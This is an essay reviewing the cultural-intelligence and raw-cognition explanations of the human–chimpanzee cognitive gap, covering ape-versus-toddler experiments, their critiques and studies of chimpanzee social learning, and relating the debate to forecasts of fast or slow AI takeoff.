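# The cultural-intelligence hypothesis and sudden gains in AI capability

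## The human–chimpanzee gap and why AI forecasters argue about it

The cultural-intelligence hypothesis, from comparative psychology and anthropology, holds that humans can do so much that other apes cannot mainly because they develop skills for learning from others early in life. On this view, these skills give each person access to knowledge that earlier people accumulated. The rival raw-cognition account holds that humans do better mainly because each human brain is better at reasoning, remembering and learning in general. Researchers who study human evolution began this debate, and AI forecasters have since joined it because human evolution looks like a case where a modest change to a thinking system had an enormous effect.

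### The size of the gap

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated several million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Chimpanzees have also evolved since then, so they are only a rough stand-in for our common ancestor. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, estimate that the human brain more than tripled in size over the last few million years. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, put it at roughly three times the size of a great ape's. Brains use so much energy that tripling their size is a serious burden for any animal, but the increase still looks small compared with the difference in what the two species do.

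That difference includes geographic range as well as language, mathematics and science. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) trace the spread of people who left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago. They reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 and almost the southern tip of South America by 13,000. By 5,000 years ago humans lived in nearly every land habitat except Antarctica and some islands. No other land vertebrate has a range that wide, and chimpanzees never left tropical Africa. Boyd and colleagues add that local genetic change played only a fairly small part in the human expansion. For example, the descendants of tropical foragers learned to hunt seals through sea ice without first evolving into a new species.

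### The raw-cognition account

Herrmann and colleagues argue against this account, which they call the "general intelligence hypothesis". It holds that larger brains let humans perform every kind of mental operation more efficiently, so they remember more, learn and perceive faster, draw more robust inferences and plan further ahead. If this fully explains the gap, humans should outperform other apes by a similar margin on every task, whether it involves a hidden piece of food or another creature's intentions.

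Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) defend a modern version in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They argue that genetic change increased the brain's overall capacity to process information and to share it among systems such as memory, attention and learning. They say this general difference confounds the evidence for special human faculties, because a child who does well on a social task may simply be holding more in mind. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Piantadosi calls the competing explanations "silver bullet" theories because each credits a single cognitive change.

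A purely quantitative increase in brainpower can produce abilities that look wholly new. For example, an animal has to remember four items to notice that a sequence runs ABAB. An animal that can hold only three will never see the pattern, however long it trains, but one extra slot of memory makes the pattern visible. On the raw-cognition account, culture also follows from brainpower, because cleverer individuals invent more that is worth copying and understand more of what they copy.

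The psychologist Steven Pinker, and John Tooby and Leda Cosmides before him, proposed a related view. As Boyd and colleagues describe it, other animals have "dedicated" intelligence, which suits particular problems in particular places, while humans have "improvisational" intelligence. People build mental models of cause and effect and use them to devise traps, weapons and poisons on the spot. Pinker's *The cognitive niche* also ties intelligence to a socially interdependent way of life, so this view is not quite the raw-cognition account. Still, individual reasoning matters most in it, and learning from others mainly makes information easier to get.

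### Three claims under one name

At least three claims go by the name "cultural intelligence hypothesis", and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

Herrmann and colleagues, including the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, argue that humans have evolved particular skills for social learning (learning by watching or interacting with others, or from what they have made), for communication, and for "theory of mind", the grasp of what others see, want and know. In their account, these skills appear very early and serve as a "bootstrap" for other abilities. Children use them to pick up a language, then to learn a livelihood from people who are already good at it, and in many societies to learn writing and arithmetic at school. If this is right, a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. There should also be an age,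 before schooling, at which children handle the physical world about as well as apes do but are already far ahead socially. Herrmann and colleagues tested this prediction on toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans. Tennie and Over (2012), in *Cultural intelligence is key to explaining human tool use*, similarly argue that a small number of key traits is enough to explain how modern humans use tools.

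An early-developing skill need not be a separate evolved faculty. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a proposal that traces the human–chimpanzee difference to how helpless human babies are. A curious young chimpanzee can go off and explore, but an equally curious human baby can't yet move around, so it watches its caregivers, and the habit of attending to people lasts into later life. If that is right, slow motor development explains part of what looks like a special talent for learning from others.

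The anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich put the most weight on cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that a population improves over generations because each learner builds on what earlier ones left. One of their examples is the Central Inuit bow. A powerful bow is easy to make from a long stave of yew, but these hunters had only driftwood, horn and antler. They made short bows, thin from front to back and wide near the centre, with the tips curving away from the archer, and lashed a web of sinew along the back, the side that stretches when the archer draws. Each of these choices solves a mechanical problem, but nobody had to solve them all, and Boyd and colleagues point out that people often do not understand why their own tools and customs work. Henrich's image for this is that we stand on the shoulders of "a very large pyramid of hobbits", as quoted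 in *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming* (Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska, 2024).

The primatologists Carel van Schaik and Judith Burkart argue that, across many species, a good brain is more useful when animals have plenty of chances to learn from one another, because there is more for it to learn. Natural selection then favours better learners, which also improves the animals' ability to solve problems alone. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tested this by comparing Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species, using zoo animals kept in similar conditions. The Sumatrans solved problems better and explored more cautiously. That fits the claim, though some other difference between the islands where the two species evolved could also explain the result.

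If van Schaik and Burkart are right, culture makes individuals cleverer, so this last claim is far from a denial of individual intelligence. Whiten (2017), in *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?*, sees a paradox, because researchers also often suggest that an animal that can copy has less need to think for itself. Resolving it requires specifying when social learning favours intelligence and when it replaces it.

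All three claims can be true together because they concern different timescales: one childhood, many generations, and the evolution of a species. Muthukrishna and colleagues built a model in which the three processes reinforce one another. In the model, knowledge starts to accumulate under a few narrow conditions, including high transmission fidelity, meaning a good chance that a skill or fact passes correctly from one learner to the next. A larger stock of knowledge favours brains that are better at social learning and at storing what they learn, and those brains add to the stock. Infants' social skills would be the entry point to such a loop. One claim can also be false while another is true. For example, toddlers might have special social skills even if hunting or climate drove most of the growth in the human brain.

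The raw-cognition account can also be partly right. Boyd and colleagues think the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and theory of mind, but they deny that this is enough to explain human success. So the two camps mostly disagree about whether raw cognition is the main cause of that success.

### What one person can do and what a population can do

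Much of the dispute comes from confusing individual ability with collective power. Individual ability is what one creature can work out or remember when it faces a task alone. Collective power is what a population can do to its surroundings with all its numbers, tools and stored knowledge. Herrmann and colleagues measured individual ability when they scored a toddler's search for a hidden reward, while the spread of humans across the globe is evidence of collective power.

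The claim that humans are vastly more intelligent than chimpanzees can refer to individual ability or to what humans have achieved collectively. People who support it by pointing to cities or spacecraft are citing things that no individual could make. If they then explain the cities by the size of one brain, a threefold increase in brain tissue seems to have produced something like a millionfold increase in intelligence. There may have been a large jump in individual ability, but spacecraft are not evidence of one, because a small jump combined with a long accumulation of knowledge could have produced them too.

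Even in an adult tested alone, some of what looks like individual ability is culture the adult absorbed earlier. An engineer without books or colleagues still remembers number words, written notation and methods learned from other people over the years. This is why Herrmann and colleagues chose children of two and a half, who had not yet learned to read or started school.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, considers the argument from human evolution to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. The group finds it unclear whether humans succeed through vastly superior individual intelligence or vastly superior group intelligence, which innovations such as language made possible. It also leaves open whether individual humans are radically better than apes on any particular measure, and how much of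 human success such a difference would explain.

### Takeoff and discontinuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. "Fast" and "slow" describe how abrupt it is. To make these terms precise, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test in a 2018 essay. Takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff would involve rapid growth. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year the world economy needs about 23 years to double.

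A worked case from the forum discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows roughly where the line between slow and fast takeoff falls. It assumes that AI can replace people at any work, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is 100, the first one-year doubling of the total, from 200 to 400, comes when AI output climbs from 100 to 300. In the four years before that, AI output grew from about 1 to 100 and the total from about 101 to 200, which ordinary growth in human output is enough to push past a doubling. This takeoff is therefore slow, but only just. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling comes when it goes from 12.5 to 125. The economy has hardly departed from its usual path when that year begins, so this takeoff is fast.

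Christiano's test uses world economic output, so it tracks AI's power in the world rather than its exam scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, objects to this framing (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expects output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends, with no warning in the economic data.

A discontinuity, more narrowly, is a jump in a measured capability well beyond what its earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, a new design that reaches 800 today represents 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group counts jumps of more than ten years as moderate and those of more than a hundred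 as large. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) reports ten clear cases of large discontinuities among technologies that people had suggested because they seemed abrupt.

A sudden jump in AI capability and a fast takeoff can each happen without the other. In 2007, computer chess jumped ahead of its trend by a little over five years' progress, with little effect on the world economy. AI that helps build better AI could produce a fast takeoff through small steps, each only slightly quicker than the last, without any single jump.

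### Models, scaffolds and shared memory

An AI system can improve because its model improves or because something around the model does. Model scale means the size of the model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. An agent is a model that acts towards a goal, such as by running programs or editing files, as well as answering. A scaffold is the software around a fixed model that gives it tools, memory, instructions, repeated attempts or other agents to work with. Shared memory is a store of notes, code, skills or results that one agent writes and others can use.

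Suppose a shop owner gives a model a file of 40,000 orders and asks for the median order in March. Without tools, the model has to read as much of the file as it can and estimate, and it will probably be wrong. With a code tool, it writes a ten-line program, runs it and reports the result. The arithmetic is now exact, but the answer may still be wrong, because this shop writes dates with the day before the month and records refunds as negative orders. An earlier run of the same model discovered both facts by trial and error and left a note. A new run that reads the note gets the right answer on the first attempt.

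Nobody retrained the model, so its scale stayed constant. The code tool is part of the scaffold. The note is shared memory, and reading it is social learning in the sense above, since the later run learns from something another run made. Transmission fidelity also matters, because if the earlier run had misread the refunds, its note would have passed the mistake to every run that relied on it.

### The inference at issue

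Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than a tenth of the human impact on the environment, while Christiano thinks the comparison is weak evidence about technology that people deliberately optimise for usefulness. They disagree over an inference from human evolution to AI. A small biological change separated humans from an ape-like ancestor and had a huge effect, so a small change to an AI system might also have a huge effect, and have it suddenly. On the raw-cognition account, that small change would be in the model itself, in its scale or design. On the cultural-intelligence hypothesis, it could be in how well a system learns from others and how much they have left for it to learn. A developer can alter both through the scaffold and the shared memory without changing the model.

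## Tests that compare apes with young children

Herrmann and colleagues compared apes with toddlers to test two predictions. The raw-cognition account predicts that toddlers will do better on every kind of problem, while the cultural-intelligence hypothesis predicts that they will do better only on problems about other people.

### The 2007 experiment

The team tested 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 at a care centre in Indonesian Borneo, and 105 children from a medium-sized German city. The children were all two and a half years old, give or take two months, and had been using language for about a year.

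Each participant worked through the 16 tasks of the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which took three to five hours spread over several days. In most tasks, a human experimenter sat behind a table and faced the child or ape through a clear plastic window or a mesh panel. The participant chose between hiding places by poking a finger through a hole. Ten tasks were about objects, and the team grouped them into scales for space, quantities and causality. The other six were about other individuals, with scales for social learning, communication and theory of mind.

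| Scale | Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Remember where a reward is | 91% | 95% | 85% |
| Space | Track a reward after a hidden move (object permanence) | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Space | Track a reward through a rotation | 55% | 56% | 46% |
| Space | Track a reward as locations change (transposition) | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Quantities | Tell which amount is larger | 71% | 66% | 64% |
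| Quantities | Do the same after amounts are added | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Causality | Infer from a noise where the reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Causality | Infer it from a change in something's shape | 83% | 68% | 64% |
| Causality | Reach a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Causality | Pick the tool that would work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| Social learning | Copy a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
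| Communication | Use a person's cues to find a reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Communication | Gesture to a person to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Communication | Suit the gesture to what the person is attending to | 59% | 34% | 26% |
| Theory of mind | Follow a person's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Theory of mind | Work out what a person was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

Children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68% correct on the physical scales, and orangutans averaged 59%. On the social scales, children averaged about 74%, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural-intelligence hypothesis, because better memory or faster learning should have raised the children's scores in both domains, and the children led only in the social one. The researchers suggest that a two-year-old's grasp of the physical world is still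 roughly that of the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, who lived some six million years ago.

The widest gap came when an experimenter showed how to get a treat out of a plastic tube. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, the toddlers followed the example while the apes tried to bite the tube and break it open. (Whether apes can copy know-how at all is a separate dispute, with its own experiments.)

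### How solid the physical tie is

Chimpanzees and children tied on physical problems on average, but results on individual tasks were quite uneven. Chimpanzees did better at transposition, adding quantities and, by a huge margin, using a stick. Children did better at object permanence and at the three causality tasks that required a judgement before acting.

The stick task consisted of a single trial, yet it counts as much as any other causality task. Without it, averaging the remaining published scores in the same way gives children about 73% on physical problems and chimpanzees about 67%. The children then lead instead of tying, though by much less than on social problems.

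The children's lead on causal judgements prompted Herrmann and colleagues to offer an alternative reading, in which humans may be distinctive in understanding unseen causes of any kind, including other people's thoughts. They think this ability could have evolved first for understanding minds and later extended to objects. Still, a general talent for inferring hidden causes is much closer to the raw-cognition account than a specialised talent for learning from others is.

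The gap between children and chimpanzees on the social tests is also uneven, with about two-thirds of it coming from the social-learning scale, which consisted of one task with three trials. Without that scale, children average about 69% on the social tests and chimpanzees 49%. All three species did equally well at gesturing to get a hidden reward.

Guessing makes the two domains hard to compare. A participant who doesn't know where the reward is will still find it a third or half of the time. Nine of the ten physical tasks allowed such lucky guesses, compared with two of the six social tasks. If a child knows the answer on 60% of trials and an ape on 30%, and both guess between two cups the rest of the time, the child scores 80% and the ape 65%, so a real gap of 30 points looks like 15. Guessing can't turn a clear lead into a tie, but it makes a lead in the physical domain look smaller than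 an equal lead in the social domain.

A more basic worry is that the battery may not be sensitive enough to measure raw ability. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* counts ten more primate species, from bonobos to mouse lemurs, that later took all or part of it. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave it to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that their results were largely comparable with those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens, whose brains are a small fraction of the size of a chimpanzee's, did about as well as great apes on a similar set of tasks.

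If baboons and ravens roughly match chimpanzees on these problems, a toddler who matches a chimpanzee could still have a far more capable brain. The battery does detect some differences, since chimpanzees beat orangutans on it. But the physical tasks may have been too easy to need a bigger brain, so the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on them looks like weak evidence against the raw-cognition account.

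### Upbringing, cages and human testers

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) question the evidence for the social gap in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*. They reviewed nine studies that compared apes directly with humans and credited humans with better social understanding. They argue that the two groups differed in much more than species in every study. They liken this to the US Army's early intelligence tests, on which recent immigrants scored worse than longer-settled ones. Some psychologists attributed that difference to inborn ability when familiarity with English and American customs was the obvious explanation.

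Leavens and colleagues find five such differences in the 2007 experiment. Only the apes sat in cages. The apes had spent their lives in institutions, while the children had spent theirs with people who point at things and hand them over. Parents mostly volunteer their children for studies like this by answering advertisements, whereas researchers test whichever apes are available. The testing procedures also differed, as did the ages of the participants, with the apes ranging from 3 to 21 years old.

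Leavens's reanalysis of an earlier experiment offers some evidence that upbringing matters. In the experiment, children were better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. But two of the eight apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up in human surroundings, and those two did about as well as the children. Two animals picked out afterwards are weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect if practice with human gestures drives the scores.

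The test procedure can also affect the results. In another of the nine studies, about half of the one-year-olds pointed at toys less than two metres away without moving closer. None of ten apes gestured at food before crossing a six-metre gap to get near it. Leavens and colleagues had earlier tested 166 chimpanzees with food about as far away as the children's toys, and about half also signalled from where they were.

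Not all of these differences could produce the pattern that Herrmann and colleagues found. Living in a cage or an unlucky sample should lower an ape's physical scores as well as its social ones, but the chimpanzees did not score low on the physical tasks. Upbringing is the serious problem, because long practice with pointing and demonstrations would help on exactly the tasks where the children did better. However, explaining the results by upbringing gives little support to the raw-cognition account. It would weaken the claim that children's social skills are an evolved speciality, but strengthen the case that growing up among people who point and demonstrate makes a mind more capable.

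Being older helped the chimpanzees on at least one physical task. They did much better than the children at using a stick as a tool, but they were ten years old on average, and younger apes have since done badly at using tools.

The primatologist Frans de Waal raised a different objection, telling the Los Angeles Times that only the toddlers had been tested by members of their own species. He, Boesch and colleagues pursued the point in a 2008 letter to *Science*, *Comparing social skills of children and apes*. An ape might copy another ape, or follow its gaze, more readily than it would a human stranger's actions or gaze.

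Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated the objection that apes might do worse with a human experimenter. They say that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, apes did not perform significantly differently with a human partner than with another ape. They had also measured how readily participants approached unfamiliar people and objects, and the apes were bolder than the children. An ape's boldness was unrelated to its social scores. The apes were therefore probably not too nervous of the experimenter to perform, though an ape can be at ease with a person and still find that person's gestures uninformative.

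Domestic dogs show how hard it is to separate inherited ability from the effects of upbringing. Herrmann and colleagues point out that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones, and that people have, in a sense, bred dogs to live in human cultures. But pet dogs also grow up in human homes. Leavens and colleagues raise the same problem with a study in which dogs beat chimpanzees at fetching objects that a person pointed to, because breeding and the way researchers recruited the animals could each explain the result.

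More recent work gives the critics some support. In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026) gave six tasks to 48 apes of four species in ten sessions over a year and a half. Lasting differences between individuals predicted the scores better than passing circumstances did. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, an ape's group, sex, rearing and experience of research were all strong predictors. So a species average depends a good deal on which apes are in the sample.

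### What happens after the age of two

A tie between apes and children aged two and a half is weak evidence about adults, because a toddler's brain is far from mature. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, note that bigger brains take longer to mature than smaller ones. If the extra human brain tissue takes several years to come into full use, children would perform about as well as apes at two and better than them later, even if culture contributed nothing.

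In *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (2014), Wobber and a team that included Herrmann and Tomasello gave nine social and five physical tasks to 48 children and to 49 chimpanzees and bonobos. Both groups included two-, three- and four-year-olds, which dealt with the complaint about age. The children did better on the social tasks at every age. On the physical tasks, the researchers found no significant difference at two, but the children were ahead at three and further ahead at four, while the apes' scores barely changed with age.

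The tie at age two is again somewhat uncertain because it rests on only 16 children and 15 apes, too few to detect a modest difference. Also, by the study's own pass marks, children had mastered object permanence, transposition and number by age two, while apes did not master them until three or four.

Wobber's team followed 44 young apes for three years to check whether apes just develop later than children. This seemed possible because chimpanzees and bonobos usually don't wean until four and only then have to find all their own food. Between the first and last rounds of tests, the apes improved by about 9% on the physical tasks and 6% on the social ones, while the children's scores rose by more than 30% over a similar span of ages. Six adult apes who took the same tests each year showed no significant improvement, so practice probably doesn't account for the young apes' gains. Even at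 eight, the apes had not met the standard for copying a demonstration or for completing an action they had seen someone try and fail to do.

The team also checked some of the objections about rearing and testers. Thirteen apes raised by their mothers did no better on the social tasks than 13 matched orphans, although they did better on the physical tasks overall. This doesn't show how an ape raised like a human child would perform. Wobber argues that cues from an unfamiliar species should handicap two-year-old and four-year-old apes alike, so the use of human testers can't explain why the children improved so much faster. It also can't easily explain the children's growing lead on physical tasks, where the experimenter matters less.

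Both accounts predict that growing lead, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Under the cultural-intelligence hypothesis, children pull away because two more years of language and instruction have taught them things about objects, while under the raw-cognition account it is because their brains are maturing.

Wobber's team also tried to find out which skills come first. They counted one task as a prerequisite for another if no child passed the second without passing the first. One task checked whether a child looked at an experimenter's face when the experimenter teasingly pulled a toy away, and it was a prerequisite for seven other tasks. No physical task was a prerequisite for a social one among the children, but several were among the apes.

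This fits the idea that social skills help children develop their other skills, but the rule can make an easy task look like a prerequisite whether or not it helps. If nearly every child passes the easy task, hardly any can fail it and still pass a harder one. Here, a child could pass by looking at a face on only one of three trials.

Language may also explain part of the children's social lead. The 2007 children had been talking for about a year, so they were already immersed in a culture, even though they couldn't read. But they did not outscore chimpanzees on the physical average, which suggests that language takes a while to change how a child deals with objects. Wobber accepts that the data cannot separate social skill from language. The paper proposes comparing ordinary children with children who lack spoken language, and also studying animals such as dogs and meerkats, which have no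 language but may cooperate or learn socially better than apes.

### Memory and self-control

The best way to make the raw-cognition case would be to find a general capacity in which humans clearly exceed apes and show that it produces their other cognitive advantages. Cantlon and Piantadosi propose the amount of information a brain can hold and process. The 2007 battery was unlikely to detect a difference in that capacity, because its only task devoted to memory had three trials and all three species got at least 85% right.

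The related idea of executive functions covers the control processes people use when habit or impulse isn't enough. Burkart and colleagues list three main ones: working memory (holding information in mind while using it), inhibition, and flexible switching between rules. In humans, these are closely related to general intelligence. Working memory scores have an average correlation with it of about 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match.

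In the 2007 tests, the two-and-a-half-year-olds were already better than either ape species at holding back an impulse, so they had some general advantage even at the age of the supposed tie. This supports the raw-cognition view less than it might seem to, because in all three species better inhibition went with better scores on the physical tasks but had no link to scores on the social ones. Self-control of this sort therefore doesn't look like the reason the children did so well on the social tasks.

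In a later comparison, three-year-old children and chimpanzees showed very similar self-control, and six-year-olds showed more. Children also start school at about six, so the difference could again come from the brain or from schooling.

It's difficult to measure one executive function in isolation, because a task meant to measure memory usually needs some inhibition as well. *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* describes nine tasks, three for each function, that were given to chimpanzees and to children aged three to five without spoken instructions. Using several different tasks per function let the researchers check whether scores reflected the function or a quirk of one task. Few comparisons of apes and humans have been this careful. The 2007 battery, for example, used only one task for social learning.

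One famous result, however, seems to show that chimpanzees have better memory than people. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported on Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who had learned the order of the numerals. A screen flashed several numerals for about a fifth of a second and then covered them with white squares. Ayumu could touch the squares in the right order more accurately than university students could. If chimpanzees really have better working memory than people, that would be evidence against the raw-cognition account.

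But Ayumu had practised a great deal and the students had not. When other researchers gave people extended practice, those people reached similar scores. The task also depends on taking in a brief image, which is only part of what working memory does in planning or reasoning. So neither result shows whether chimpanzees or humans have the larger working memory capacity.

### General intelligence within and across species

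People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a statistical factor called g, which typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's test scores. If apes and monkeys have something similar, evolution may have enlarged a general ability that was already there, as the raw-cognition account requires.

Burkart and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found it consistent with general intelligence (g) in rodents and primates. They consider the case stronger for rodents, because researchers have rarely checked whether g in primates corresponds to reasoning and flexible behaviour. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues used a large battery of tasks to test for g in cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey.

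Burkart and colleagues keep to van Schaik and Burkart's claim that social learning favours cleverer individuals, because it always involves a lot of individual learning. A young orangutan that watches its mother open a fruit still has to practise, and one that learns faster from practice gains more from watching. Burkart and colleagues do not conclude that culture matters less, and if they are right, strong evidence of general intelligence in apes would not count against culture as the cause of human success.

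Other researchers doubt that g can explain this much. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call it a statistical abstraction and deny that it is a trait of the mind. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar point in the title of their paper, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Burkart and colleagues themselves describe a model in which mental skills start out independent and strengthen one another as a child grows, so scores would become correlated without a single underlying ability.

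In addition, traits that vary together within a species don't necessarily differ together between species. People with long arms tend to have long legs, and the same is presumably true of gibbons, so both species have a general factor for limb length. But gibbons differ from people mainly in having much longer arms relative to their legs. Similarly, finding a strong g among chimpanzees and another among humans would not show whether the two species differ in g or in something more specific.

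Correlations between tasks seem to differ between apes and children. Wobber reports that when Herrmann and others later reanalysed scores from the 2007 participants, they found a factor for spatial skills in both species, but a separate social factor only in the children. In Wobber's own data, 38 pairs of tasks correlated among the children and five among the apes. After correction for the number of comparisons, eight pairs remained for the children and none for the apes.

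In the 2026 results, Bohn and colleagues found substantial correlations among the non-social tasks, as one would expect if apes have some general reasoning ability. The social tasks did not correlate with the non-social tasks or with one another. Unreliable tests could also produce this result, but four of five tasks had proved reliable in an earlier round of this work, *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*.

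So an ape's "social score" in these studies may be an average of several unrelated skills. That makes it risky to read the 2007 averages as showing that chimpanzees have half as much social intelligence as a toddler. It is also consistent with the idea that humans changed partly in how their social skills fit together. Bohn told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody has yet built tests specifically for the different parts of great ape cognition, and that the sample was small. Small samples may soon be less of a problem, because Sánchez-Amaro, Ebel van Wijk and colleagues (2026) have compiled 18 years of data on great apes in *EVApeCognition*.

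## Experiments on copying and improving skills

In the 2007 battery, children and apes differed most when they had to copy a solution. This result bears on whether apes can have cumulative culture. If apes cannot copy know-how, which means learning from another individual how to perform a skill, a good technique is lost when its inventor dies unless another ape reinvents it. Apes may have a little cumulative culture if they can copy know-how but do so slowly or rarely, in which case they differ from humans in degree.

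### The zone of latent solutions

Claudio Tennie and his colleagues have argued since 2009 that apes do not copy know-how unless people have raised or trained them. Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020) explain this view in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*. They propose that a young chimpanzee that sees its mother cracking nuts becomes interested in nuts and stones and spends time where there are plenty of both. This makes it much more likely to start cracking nuts, but it works out the technique for itself.

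The zone of latent solutions is the range of behaviours that members of a species can invent alone, given the right materials, age and motivation. Tennie and colleagues think ape cultures lie largely or wholly inside this zone. Humans have one too, but they can go beyond it by copying things they could not reinvent on their own, such as a Shakespeare play.

This would explain why the members of an ape group behave alike without copying one another. Tennie and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of the telephone game. In the usual version, each player whispers a sentence to the next, and it soon changes beyond recognition. In the other, each player only taps the next on the shoulder, and a helper then whispers "The fox jumps over the fence" to the player who was tapped. All the players end up with nearly the same sentence, although none heard it from another player.

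Tennie and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chimpanzee stone tools. Archaeologists have found nut-cracking tools about 4,300 years old that could have been used for the same technique chimpanzees use today. If each generation had copied the last, small errors should have built up over that time. However, they accept that a technique can also stay the same because it is hard to improve. People certainly copy one another, yet they still use a kind of bone tool that Neanderthals made.

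The hypothesis predicts that an ape will not learn a skill from others if it could never have invented that skill itself. To test this, researchers need a task that apes fail on their own and an ape that can demonstrate the solution.

### Skills that chimpanzees failed to invent

Kathelijne Koops and her colleagues carried out the first half of such a test in the wild, in *Field experiments find no evidence that chimpanzee nut cracking can be independently innovated* (2022). They worked with chimpanzees in Guinea's Nimba Mountains that do not crack nuts, although some neighbouring groups do. According to the University of Zurich's *Cracking Chimpanzee Culture*, the team set out oil palm nuts with stones, then added a palm fruit, then offered nuts that were already cracked, and finally tried a species of nut that is easier to crack. Over more than a year, 35 parties of chimpanzees visited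 and 11 examined the materials closely, but no chimpanzee cracked or ate a nut.

Koops concludes that chimpanzees need a demonstrator to learn from. But the chimpanzees tested ignored even the opened nuts, so they may not have recognised them as food. The experiment also included no demonstrator, so it could not show whether chimpanzees would learn nut cracking from one.

Evidence from elsewhere is just as hard to interpret. *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees* reports that none of the captive animals in its experiment cracked nuts with tools. In an earlier study, a chimpanzee named Mawa did so with no apparent demonstrator to copy, but so quickly that the researchers suspected previous experience. A report of nut cracking in Cameroon, about 1,700 kilometres from the West African groups known for it, would suggest a separate invention, but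 it is based on tools found on the ground and sounds that observers took to be cracking.

Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) avoided both weaknesses of the Guinea experiment in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*. They put a puzzle box in the enclosure of each of two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, at a sanctuary in Zambia. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer and hold it open while putting the ball into a hole in the drawer. When the drawer went back in, the box released peanuts.

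The boxes were left out for three months with about 75 balls scattered around each. The chimpanzees wanted the peanuts, since each group once broke the lid off and ate the supply, but none got the drawer to work. The boxes stayed for another eight months with less supervision, and the researchers never found a ball inside.

The researchers then trained one female from each group, out of sight of the others. Even with hints from people, neither understood the box immediately. Once trained, they used it in front of their groups during 39 two-hour sessions over two months, and 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill. Each of them had watched at least nine successes from within 1.5 metres.

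To check whether watching others explained the learning, the team compared the order in which chimpanzees learned with the record of who had watched whom. They estimated that each success a chimpanzee watched raised its learning rate by at least 46% of the rate for learning alone. At the minimum of 46%, a chimpanzee that had seen ten successes would learn about 5.6 times as fast as one that had seen none.

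Even so, only about one in five of the untrained chimpanzees learned the skill, so its transmission fidelity was low, even with a demonstrator at work for two months. Rachel solved the box after watching nine successes, while Renate watched 406 and never solved it.

The experiment has some weaknesses. A thief stole recordings of hundreds of attempts from the first three months, which leaves less evidence of how hard the animals tried. For the demonstrations, the researchers also moved the box to the fence and handed out the peanuts themselves. They could have tested whether this new setup affected the results by giving it to a third group without a trained demonstrator. It probably didn't make the difference, since the animals had already gone eleven months without a single success.

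### Learning a skill without copying the movements

The chimpanzees may have learned from others without copying know-how. Seeing others succeed made them more likely to start handling the box and quicker to solve it once they had started, so the demonstrations did more than draw attention to the box. But an observer may have learned only that the ball belongs in the drawer, and then worked out the movements itself. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think their results suggest know-how copying, though they leave identifying the mechanism to later studies.

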